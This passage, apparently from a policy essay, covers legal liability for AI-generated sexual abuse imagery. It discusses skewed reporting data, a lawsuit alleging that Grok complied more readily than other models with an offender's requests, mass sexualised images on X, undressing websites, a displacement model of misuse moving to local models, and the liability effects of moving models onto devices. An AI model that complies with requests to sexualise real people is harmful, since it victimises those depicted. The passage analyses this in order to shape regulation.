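Official reports are a poor guide to which tools offenders use, because companies report users of the models they host, but running a downloaded model generates no reports. Even among companies, the number of reports mostly reflects which ones search for abuse material. According to NCMEC, Amazon filed the vast majority of AI-related reports in 2025, after finding abuse images in material it had collected for training.

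The court cases show that convenience also matters. The plaintiffs' lawyer told NPR that police said one plaintiff's stepfather chose Grok because it complied more readily than other models. He could have set up an open-weight model, but he used a hosted one. If Grok had refused, he might have switched to a local model or looked for another website.

Ease of use appears to have a much larger effect on casual misuse. Anyone with the right computer could alter photographs locally from 2022, but an estimated 3 million sexualised images appeared on X in 11 days when users could get one by typing a short reply. Websites that digitally undress people in photographs are also popular. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 of them in 2024, and his office counted more than 200 million visits to the sites in six months. These sites are hosted services, often built on open-weight models,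 so some of the people whom a large provider turns away will use a smaller provider's server rather than their own laptops. Authorities can still pursue the smaller provider, its payment company and its advertisers.

A rule against misuse of hosted models can increase harm if enough of the misuse moves to local models. Let *s* be the share of blocked misuse that moves, and *k* the harm of a local image relative to a hosted one, which may be above 1 because nobody can detect the local image. The rule reduces harm if *s* × *k* is less than 1. If a local image is three times as harmful, more than a third of the misuse would have to move before the rule increased harm. At that ratio, if 10 percent of 3 million images moved, harm would still fall by 70 percent. Nobody has measured *s*, but installing a model takes far more effort than replying to a post, so *s* is probably low for casual users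 and high for committed offenders.

The displacement argument is therefore weak against a duty to have reasonable safeguards, because those safeguards mainly stop casual users. It is stronger against a penalty for every failure, however careful the provider was. Once safeguards block ordinary requests, the remaining attempts come increasingly from people willing to install another tool, while lawful users lose features. Minnesota's ban avoids part of this problem because it also covers downloaded software, but a state will struggle to collect a penalty from an anonymous developer abroad.

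### The incentive to move processing onto devices

Liability may also lead companies to move their models onto users' devices. A company that processes nothing has no logs to disclose and no flags to review, and the user pays for the electricity. The company also avoids laws that apply only to services. The rule-making power in the UK's Crime and Policing Act covers AI services on the internet, so the planned rules would probably not cover a model that runs entirely on a phone. The American duty to report child abuse material applies to providers of communications and remote computing services, and an app maker may not count as one if users' pictures never leave their devices.

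Privacy is also a good reason to move a model onto the user's device, and a court should not treat the move as evidence of bad faith. People who ask a model about an illness or a legal problem are safer if no company holds their questions. Legislators can still discourage evasion by placing duties on whoever markets the capability, wherever the computation happens. The EU already does this with its nudification ban and its marking rules, so a company that moves its image editor from its servers to customers' phones is still bound by both.

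Businesses that deploy AI have a similar choice. If the insurer replaces its hosted summariser with an open-weight model on staff laptops, no outside company reads the claim files. But the insurer becomes the system's provider under the AI Act as well as its deployer, and has to test the model and correct its errors itself. If the model is licensed "as is", as under Apache 2.0, the insurer also has no supplier to share the cost when a summary includes a made-up conviction.
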